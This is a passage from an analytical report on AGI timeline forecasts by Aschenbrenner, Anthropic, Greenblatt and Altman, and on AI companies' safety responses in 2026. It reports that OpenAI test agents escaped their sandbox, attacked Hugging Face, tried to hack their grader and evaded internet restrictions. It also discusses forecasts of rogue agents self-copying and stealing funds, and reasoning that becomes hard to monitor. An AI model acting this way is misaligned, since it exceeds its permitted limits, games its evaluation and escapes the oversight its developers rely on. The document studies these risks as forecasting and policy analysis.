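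The investor and blogger Philipp Dubach was harsher in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), counting eight technology and infrastructure predictions that had come true by May 2026 and eight political and economic ones that had failed. The successes include the rise of test-time compute, electricity as the main limit on building, and near-perfect AI scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Dubach thinks a vivid story with dates is a good way to forecast steady trends, such as spending on chips, but a bad way to forecast elections and changes of leadership.

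The even score depends on which claims a reviewer picks, but the pattern is convincing. Aschenbrenner predicted very well what companies would build and buy. That supports his method for forecasting inputs, but it is weaker evidence on whether five OOMs are enough for AGI, which nobody can settle until at least the end of 2027.

### What he has said since

Aschenbrenner doesn't appear to have published a new date in 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later. On 24 November 2026, he wrote in a 167-page letter to his investors, "We are headed to full-on superintelligence in 2028." He expects superhuman automated AI researchers by the end of 2027.

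That is up to two years earlier than the 2030 of his essays, though no published account of the letter reports that he called it a revision. He hasn't announced any change to his AGI date. Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* reports that he expects AGI in 2027–2028. But it took this from another outlet and dates the letter four days later than others do, so it is poor evidence that he now expects AGI later than 2027. His fund's holdings don't reveal a date either, since a bet on chips or on Anthropic can pay off whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2032.

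晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, describes the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's letter. He estimates that AI progress as a whole is already 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it was. His fund's model predicts that 2027 will bring two to six years' worth of progress at 2024's pace, with a median of about three. From 2028 he expects AI to design chips and robots to build data centres, which would also loosen the physical limits on progress. According to Delo, he went further in an interview with *The New Yorker*, saying that progress would be five to ten times as fast in 2027.

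Much of his evidence is about how heavily the companies use their own agents. Anthropic's agents work about 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and each of its engineers delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. OpenAI's agents put in eight working days for each human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025. These figures measure how much work is attempted, not how much progress is made, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a better algorithm.

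The most precise forecast in the letter also has the weakest support. Aschenbrenner expects Claude to have fully automated half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. According to a review from the financial site ZeroHedge, reposted by Freedom Bunker, he fitted S-shaped curves to a chart of how much work Claude could do at each level of difficulty. A note under the chart states that no task has ever been rated at the hardest level and that the line for that level is an assumption. The reviewer is openly hostile, but the objection is a good one, because people will still be needed if Claude can't do the last and hardest part of the job.

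The letter came two weeks after the AI Futures Project moved its dates to 2027. Both the letter and that revision relied on METR's report about Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations. Aschenbrenner also has more at stake than most forecasters, because Anthropic is his fund's largest private investment and he is married to Amodei's chief of staff. He disclosed both facts and says he and his wife never discuss confidential company information.

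Aschenbrenner's fund lost 67% in July 2026, mostly because it had borrowed to buy AI stocks that then crashed. The loss was a failure of risk management and doesn't show that his view of the technology is wrong. Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026) quotes him as saying that many predictions "which seemed like science fiction two years ago" had come true, and that he had also learned how wrong he could be. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* agrees that the essays "more or less predicted" the building boom, but finds it hard to imagine Anthropic's revenue reaching $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, as he thinks it could. At the third quarter's growth rate, revenue would reach about $490 billion.

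### What his view of the danger rested on

Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about alignment than Kokotajlo. He thought researchers could solve it but could easily get it wrong if they rushed. Companies train models partly by having people rate the answers, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of code, nobody can check them all for a hidden flaw. His plan was to align the first systems of roughly human level with improved versions of existing methods, then have those systems work out how to align their successors.

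The short takeoff makes this plan dangerous. Within about a year, companies would go from systems with familiar designs, whose mistakes do little harm, to systems designed by AI, whose mistakes could be catastrophic. Researchers would have to replace their methods during that time, probably more than once, while relying on AI advice they couldn't fully check.

Aschenbrenner thought rivalry between the United States and China ruled out stopping AI development. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected both governments to recognise within a few years what superintelligence could do and to pour resources into winning. A country with a lead of a year or two could spend some of that time on safety, but a lead of a month or two would be too short. He concluded that the American government would, and should, take over the development of AGI.

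If AGI came in 2030 instead of 2027, the danger from a short takeoff would mostly remain, as it would in *AI 2027*. Researchers would have three more years to study alignment, but Aschenbrenner's plan leaves much of that work to human-level AI, which would also arrive three years later.

Three more years could help either China or America. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal the leading companies' methods and then build power stations and data centres faster than America could, and a delay would give it more time to do that. The companies would also have more time to improve their security, which he considered dreadful in 2024. Open models have survived too, and if a rival can download something close to the best American system, the lead he wanted to use for safety work may be too small to help, whenever superintelligence arrives.

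A delay well into the 2030s would damage his argument more. It would suggest that AGI needs many more OOMs than he thought. Lifland's point that a late date makes a slow takeoff more likely would then apply, which would weaken Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting alignment to go wrong.

Aschenbrenner now expects less time than he did before, unless politics intervenes. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* quotes him as expecting "a civilization of alien geniuses" by 2028, "barring a regulatory ban". He gives a 10% chance that governments shut AI down completely after a catastrophe. He also sees a reasonable chance that groups of rogue agents will escape in 2027, copy themselves across the internet and steal bitcoin to rent more servers. Neither is a forecast that humanity will permanently lose control. He gave no probability for that in the essays,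 so there is no earlier figure to show whether his estimate has changed with the date.

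## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

Many forecasters revised their dates in November 2026 because of Anthropic's internal figures, but the company had already published a date of its own. In March 2025, when it sent policy recommendations to the White House science office, it announced that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested this forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He knew of no other AI company with an official date.

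The term comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay of October 2024. He described a system that

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels;
- can use whatever a person working remotely uses, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans;
- carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, and asks for clarification when it needs to;
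- can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a more demanding standard than AGI as usually defined, and is close to the TED-AI milestone that Kokotajlo and Lifland use.

### How the date moved

| When | Statement | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei: could come "as early as 2026", or take much longer | 2026 onwards |
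| March 2025, blog post | Anthropic: "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| March 2025, submission to the White House | Anthropic: it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 onwards |
| September 2025 | Jack Clark, a co-founder: roughly the same view | No change |
| January 2026 | Amodei: possibly one to two years away, possibly much longer | Early 2027 to early 2028, or later |
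| June 2026 | Amodei: likely if current trends last "only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Anthropic stated the forecast most firmly in the blog post about its recommendations, where it credited the date to Amodei's essay. But Amodei had named 2026 only as the earliest possibility, and the submission itself was also more cautious. In it, Anthropic also wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Redwood Research took that to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by then, which is compatible with a much lower probability by early 2027.

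The date stayed the same through 2025 and began to slip in January 2026, when Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Semafor, he thought powerful AI "could be two years away". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he based the forecast on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI systems become predictably more capable as companies use more computing power. He wrote that powerful AI was likely if those laws held for another year or two.

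A forecast of "a year or two" gives a later date each time it is repeated. Between March 2025 and June 2026, the early end of Anthropic's range moved about half a year later and the late end more than a year later, but Amodei didn't present the June wording as a revision. He did become more confident: in January he said powerful AI was possibly close, and by June he said it was likely close, provided the scaling laws continued.

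In May 2026, Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Powerful AI should be able to do that and much more, so his estimates implied that the forecast he had confirmed eight months earlier was probably wrong.

### Greenblatt's test

Nobody can easily check whether a machine is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so Greenblatt identified three things that such a machine should be able to replace.

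1. **AI research.** It could advance AI without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers do.
2. **Other science.** In most relevant fields, it could do virtually all the research at a given company or laboratory that people can do remotely.
3. **Office work.** It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough chips to do them all at once.

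If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood Research would count the forecast as clearly false. The first is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies. Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was, and assumed about 50%. One miss at those odds wouldn't discredit a forecaster, but he thought it important that Anthropic admit the miss and revise its views.

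To test the forecast before 2027, Greenblatt derived earlier milestones by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. Greenblatt thought that in October 2025 the real world was about four months behind, where the scenario had been in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from there to powerful AI. Anthropic's forecast allowed only 17, from October 2025 to March 2027, so the same progress would have to happen in about 60% of the time.

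| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | Company engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | About 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | – | All of them, or virtually all |
| February 2027 | – | AI can do all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

The task lengths are how long the tasks would take a competent engineer with the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that AI in December 2026 would look like the table's description of March 2026. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

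His main reason was METR's trend, which pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026. He guessed that the horizon would be half as long, about one working day, on messier engineering tasks inside an AI company. Anthropic's forecast required AI to do all the engineering by then.

He thought faster research was unlikely to close the gap in time. Even if AI made engineers ten times as productive, he estimated, overall AI progress would be only about 70% faster. AI also tends to take more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best ones, and the last few skills might be especially hard to train. Even if AI had automated all engineering by the end of 2026, he would have bet against powerful AI a few months later.

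He had some sympathy for the opposing argument that there was very little history to extrapolate from. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering by itself, and by late 2025 it was fairly good at it. Companies also hadn't yet tried hard to train models for long tasks. He therefore left some room for AI to speed up engineers more than tenfold by the end of 2026.

### The milestones in 2026

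Progress was faster than Greenblatt expected. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour horizon he had projected for the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a 40-hour working week, halving it gives 20 hours of real engineering, two and a half times what he expected by December. That is still far short of his reconstruction of Anthropic's forecast, which called for two weeks in June and many months in September.

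The halving may also be too generous, since OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of the company's real research tasks that last a few hours. That success rate is closer to what Greenblatt wanted to measure, though it covers research as well as engineering. It places current progress somewhere between the first two rows of his table, which suggests that his own forecast for December is slightly too fast.

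For the speed-up of research, however, Anthropic's staff reported 12x productivity to METR, well above the 5x in the September row. The Indian Express noted that this was double what they had claimed a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but by Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a tenfold speed-up of engineers should make AI progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is also the AI Futures Project's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

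In Greenblatt's table, AI learns to handle longer tasks and speeds up engineers at the same time. In 2026 the speed-up seems to have come first. An engineer can get a great deal done by running many agents that each fail half the time, as long as he or she can spot the failures. This supports faster progress, but it isn't the automation that Anthropic's forecast depends on.

### The code forecast

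Amodei also made a shorter-range forecast in a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all" of it within twelve months.

Redwood Research judged in November 2025 that the 90% forecast had failed, though the details were complicated. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, eight months after the last date Amodei had given for 90%. Even on the most charitable reading, that he meant only code at Anthropic, he was too early by most of a year. He was still much closer than anyone who expected AI to remain a minor aid to programmers.

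The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to progress towards powerful AI. In autumn 2025, Claude was probably writing most of Anthropic's committed code, but employees estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster. A model can write thousands of routine lines while people still make the decisions that determine how good the program is.

### Powerful AI as the window opens

By the start of December 2026 the forecast window was open, and no public evidence showed a system that met Amodei's definition.

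| Property | Evidence by late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Strongest in mathematics, where OpenAI claims a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids | Perhaps in some fields, not shown in most |
| Uses a remote worker's tools better than any human | Agents write software and act on the internet | Has the tools, but not that level of skill throughout |
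| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | About a week in METR's tests, but roughly half of OpenAI's short research tasks fail | Partly |
| Millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed | Agents usually finish METR's tasks several times faster than people; no public count of possible copies | Not shown |

AI also falls short of Greenblatt's first test. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, based on ratings made by the company's own models. If the figure is right, people were still leading about three quarters of the work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

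Anthropic's safety policy sets a lower threshold, called dramatic acceleration. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than extra computing power, must be a plausible cause of the speedup (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company quickly changed its position on dramatic acceleration.

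- **September.** Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. Its report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to Mowshowitz.
- **Early November.** Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and thought it already had.
- **9 November.** Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this uncertain.
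- **10 November.** In a further filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where research is heading. But expectations account for much of the change from September to November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold with the models it had in mid-July, so the September finding may have been too cautious.

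Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can check few of them. The acceleration is much clearer when the data includes three models the company trained between July and October and hasn't released. Anthropic could in principle meet its forecast with a system the public can't use. Greenblatt allowed for this, but thought strong evidence would probably come out soon afterwards.

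Amodei doesn't claim that powerful AI has arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that AI couldn't yet build its own successor without human intervention and understanding, though it might be able to "in the near future". On Greenblatt's terms, the forecast has until the middle of 2027 to come true. At double the earlier pace, those seven months would bring as much progress as a little over a year did before. That makes success more likely than the 6% chance estimated in 2025, but a system that still needs people for the most important research is far from what the forecast describes.

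### From a 25% chance to a call to slow down

In September 2025 Amodei told an Axios conference that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. He didn't define that outcome, which could cover much more than extinction. In an essay the following January he rejected "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". But he also wrote, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He thought disaster was plausible but not inevitable. AI might seize power, dictators might use it for repression, or individuals might use it to make biological weapons.

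While Amodei was warning that danger was closer, Anthropic made it easier for itself to continue development. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

Amodei's warnings grew more specific over the summer. In June he wrote that the risks were "clearly here", mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do in cyberattacks, and asked for a regulator that could block dangerous models as aviation authorities can ground aircraft. He thought AI might later threaten humanity and require stricter rules. In August Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk that its models would go out of control from "very low" to "low", The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. METR agreed that catastrophic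 risk from the July models was low.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly. He gave two reasons.

The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

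By his own account, both the pace of progress and an incident persuaded him. He had been forecasting powerful AI for around 2027 since early 2025 without asking anyone to slow down, and by June 2026 his range had moved later, so a nearer date is a poor explanation for his change of mind. In September he reported that the process he had forecast was visibly under way, and that agents much weaker than powerful AI were already doing things nobody had told them to do.

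He said he had not asked earlier because in 2023, when others called for a pause, the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Current models show some of the failures that matter. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. Kokotajlo's plan relies on a similar argument.

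### How much time the measures would buy

In the November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days for now, as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay.

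In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what each measure would achieve. The figures are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

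In Lifland's model, postponing the training run causes a median delay of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even the measure that Amodei wants Congress to adopt would therefore produce less than half of the shortest delay that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous AI, the waits would total 12 weeks.

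Amodei no longer talks about the risk as a fixed number. In November he wrote that the risk depends on what people do, and that it was a mistake to see AI as a roll of the dice with a set chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". This is consistent with his 25% estimate, which could have reflected the choices he expected people to make. But he gave no new figure, so nobody can tell whether his overall estimate has risen or fallen.

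Lifland doubts that good choices by American companies could make the risk very small. He thinks it would take many years to learn how to align superintelligence reliably, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so only an international agreement could provide the time. Amodei still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough, and that Anthropic's strategy makes no sense unless it is. That is a fair criticism of the opening of Amodei's essay, where he lists what safety depends on but gives little reason to think anyone can do it well enough in time.

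### The commercial motive

Anthropic had a commercial interest in how people received its forecasts and warnings. Amodei published the September essay while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the November one 11 days after trading began. Quartz had already read his January essay as partly a "positioning statement". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people were reading the September essay, though its author, Alberto, took Amodei at his word. Warnings that a product may soon be immensely powerful can attract investors, and strict rules can be easier for a rich company to follow than for a new competitor. Chinese state media made a similar complaint about America as a whole.

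Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this charge in the most detail. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to proceed. The company disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk, then presented it to the public as leadership on safety. Meanwhile it kept releasing the products that bring in revenue as usual, with Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before the listing.

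Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. His main reply is that caution has cost the company money. For example, it held Mythos back from February to June 2026, which he believes gave up much of a several-month lead. He also rejects the view that AI companies just need better marketing. He thinks people worry about AI because the risks are real.

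The Mythos delay is good evidence that the warnings aren't only advertising, since a company that cared only about sales would have released its best model sooner. The delay doesn't show that Anthropic will make a larger sacrifice now that it answers to shareholders. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

The motive also matters less for some claims than for others. A false statement in a share prospectus can lead to legal penalties, so the announcement that Anthropic had met its acceleration threshold deserves more trust than a blog post would, though it partly rests on a prediction. METR's finding of a speed-up is also less suspect, because Anthropic didn't write it. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would help other companies go faster. That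 is a reasonable safety argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose each one serves.

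## Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has changed the milestone he forecasts several times, which makes his dates hard to compare. Anthropic, by contrast, has forecast the same milestone since March 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has kept his forecast close to 2030, while Elon Musk keeps predicting AI smarter than any person within a year or two. All three have also warned of disaster. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking companies to stop training the largest models for six months. That May, Altman and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

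### Altman's changing target

In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", though it might take longer, Fox Business reported in *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and five thousand is 2038. His forecast was similar in May 2023, when he and two colleagues thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years.

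In his January 2025 blog essay *Reflections*, Altman (2025) was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and said OpenAI was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Five weeks later, in *Three Observations*, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He added in a footnote that he didn't intend to change the definitions in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft.

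In June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman announced that "the takeoff has started". He meant something much weaker than the takeoff in *AI 2027*. Scientists were telling him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected systems in 2026 that could produce new insights, and possibly robots in 2027 that could do useful work in the physical world. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. If mathematicians confirm the solution, Altman's forecast about new insights will look very good.

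Altman also became less interested in naming a year. AI Magazine (2025) quotes him as saying that it mattered little whether people declared AGI in 2026 or 2028, or superintelligence in 2028, 2030 or 2032, because progress followed one smooth curve. When a CNBC interviewer asked him in August 2025 whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio (2025).

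In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) contrasted this answer with Altman's confidence in January. But Altman had already complained about the term AGI in February, six months before GPT-5 came out, and his expectations hadn't obviously fallen. Fortune (2025) reported that in September he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people can't. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, because a chess program already meets it.

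In October 2025 OpenAI announced more concrete targets. During a livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman gave these goals when asked when AGI would happen. He also warned that the company might miss them, but nobody at OpenAI gave a probability of meeting them.

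| When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI surpasses experts in most fields | Conceivable by 2033 |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible from about 2030 |
| June 2025 | AGI | "2026 or 2028" |
| June 2025 | Superintelligence | "2028, 2030 or 2032" |
| September 2025 | Models that do things people can't | By 2030 |
| October 2025 | AI research intern | September 2026 |
| October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
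| Early 2026 | More of the world's intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Possibly by the end of 2028 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI internally | By the end of 2026 |

The early 2026 entry comes from Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*, and the last comes from a *TIME* interview summarised in Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). Altman's dates show no sign of the delay that Kokotajlo and Lifland saw in 2025. He has mostly moved towards the early end of his earlier ranges.

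Altman's AGI date is also the least informative of them, since OpenAI would be judging its own system by a definition that he considers weak. A system at human level "in many fields" could fall far short of the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, which must match top experts at virtually everything. If OpenAI declares AGI in December 2026, that alone won't show that forecasts of TED-AI in 2027 or 2029 were too late.

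### The research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki had already identified the intern as the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra.

The goal is easier to meet than it sounds. The definition sets no success rate, so a system could qualify while failing many of the tasks, as OpenAI's agents still did in October. A human also chooses the task, describes it clearly and stays available to help. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the tasks in the definition are much longer, at a few days.

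The intern closely resembles a software agent that Altman had imagined in *Three Observations* as a fairly junior co-worker. It could handle most tasks of up to a couple of days, but it needed a lot of supervision, did not come up with the biggest ideas and was surprisingly bad at some things. Eighteen months later, that is a good description of what OpenAI says it has. Altman gave no date for the agent, but he was right about what would come before a fully automated researcher.

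OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. It said agents worked 3.1 days for each day of human work, and researchers ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Part of that increase may come from the extra chips OpenAI bought over the same period.

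Agents did little of the high-level planning. People still decided what to study, which results to believe and whether to scale up a system. OpenAI expects this planning to take up more of its researchers' time as agents take over the rest, so the overall pace of research should rise less than the number of experiments. One of the better signs that agents really helped is that teams holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped offering the sessions.

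The March 2028 goal may have become less ambitious too. News reports from the time of the livestream and early 2026 describe the goal as a fully independent or autonomous researcher. In September OpenAI described an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Supervision could mean approving a research programme once a month or correcting the AI every hour, and OpenAI hasn't specified which. If it means hourly correction, OpenAI could meet its goal in March 2028 with an AI that is still some way short of the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher.

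### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses

The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei began in July 2026, when two models whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped from the closed test environment and reached the open internet. OpenAI first said the models were looking for other models and data on Hugging Face to help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). METR later investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

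The attack matters for forecasts of catastrophe because some of the behavior they assume has now been observed. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI hadn't given them, coordinated with one another and got past the barriers that the company relied on. The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents did little damage, OpenAI could still stop them, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they sought power beyond the test.

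OpenAI cut back its most advanced work several times over the next two months.

- **20 July.** After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. It brought the service back with many more restrictions.
- **Late July and August.** It paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some other research continued.
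- **7 August.** Early tests suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities under OpenAI's own safety rules. The company moved all work on Astra into more secure environments.
- **September.** It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent in training that had got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot.

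Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misaligned behaviour the day before it announced the intern.

The August restrictions show that a limit on one model may do little to slow a company down. In the following week, the number of chips training Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But OpenAI moved most of those chips to other models, whose share rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that total computing for this kind of training dropped by only about 2%. The restrictions may have made Astra safer to study, but they gave safety researchers little extra time because work on other models continued.

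Altman's public reaction was slow to change. On a podcast released on 25 July, five days after the shutdown, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity", and predicted that it would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". He may have recorded the episode before he knew about the attack. He also called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and promised to resist them. ABC News took this as apparent criticism of his rivals' warnings.

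### Altman on the danger

Altman had warned about AI for years before the attack. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he proposed solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without any person, company or country controlling too much of it. Late in 2025, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. In June 2026, a month before the attack, Altman and Pachocki wrote that a future in which AI automates everything "would be dangerous", according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*.

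After the summer he said more about slowing down. In September he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and backed giving independent evaluators access to AI systems (Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*). Two days after Amodei's essay, he said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company gained too much power through it (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). Pachocki also publicly called for caution that month.

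In October Altman discussed three possible futures with OpenAI's staff. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026) relays The Information's account, based on people familiar with the meeting. In the first, an international body inspects AI development, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. In the second, which Altman called the "Demis" plan after Hassabis, the leading laboratories work together in an organisation like CERN, the European physics centre. In the third, one company's self-improving AI gives it enough power to "melt" everyone else's chips, or at least keep rivals from using them. Altman seemed to favour the first and called the third "terrible". Because that scenario doesn't involve AI killing everyone, newspaper reports of it don't show that he expected extinction.

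Altman warned in a *New York Times* interview on 18 November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He thought it "would be very bad" if companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying, "I don't want to be a Labrador", by which he meant a pet that lives comfortably and decides nothing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added that models may become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, because they will do more of their computation without writing it down. OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security.

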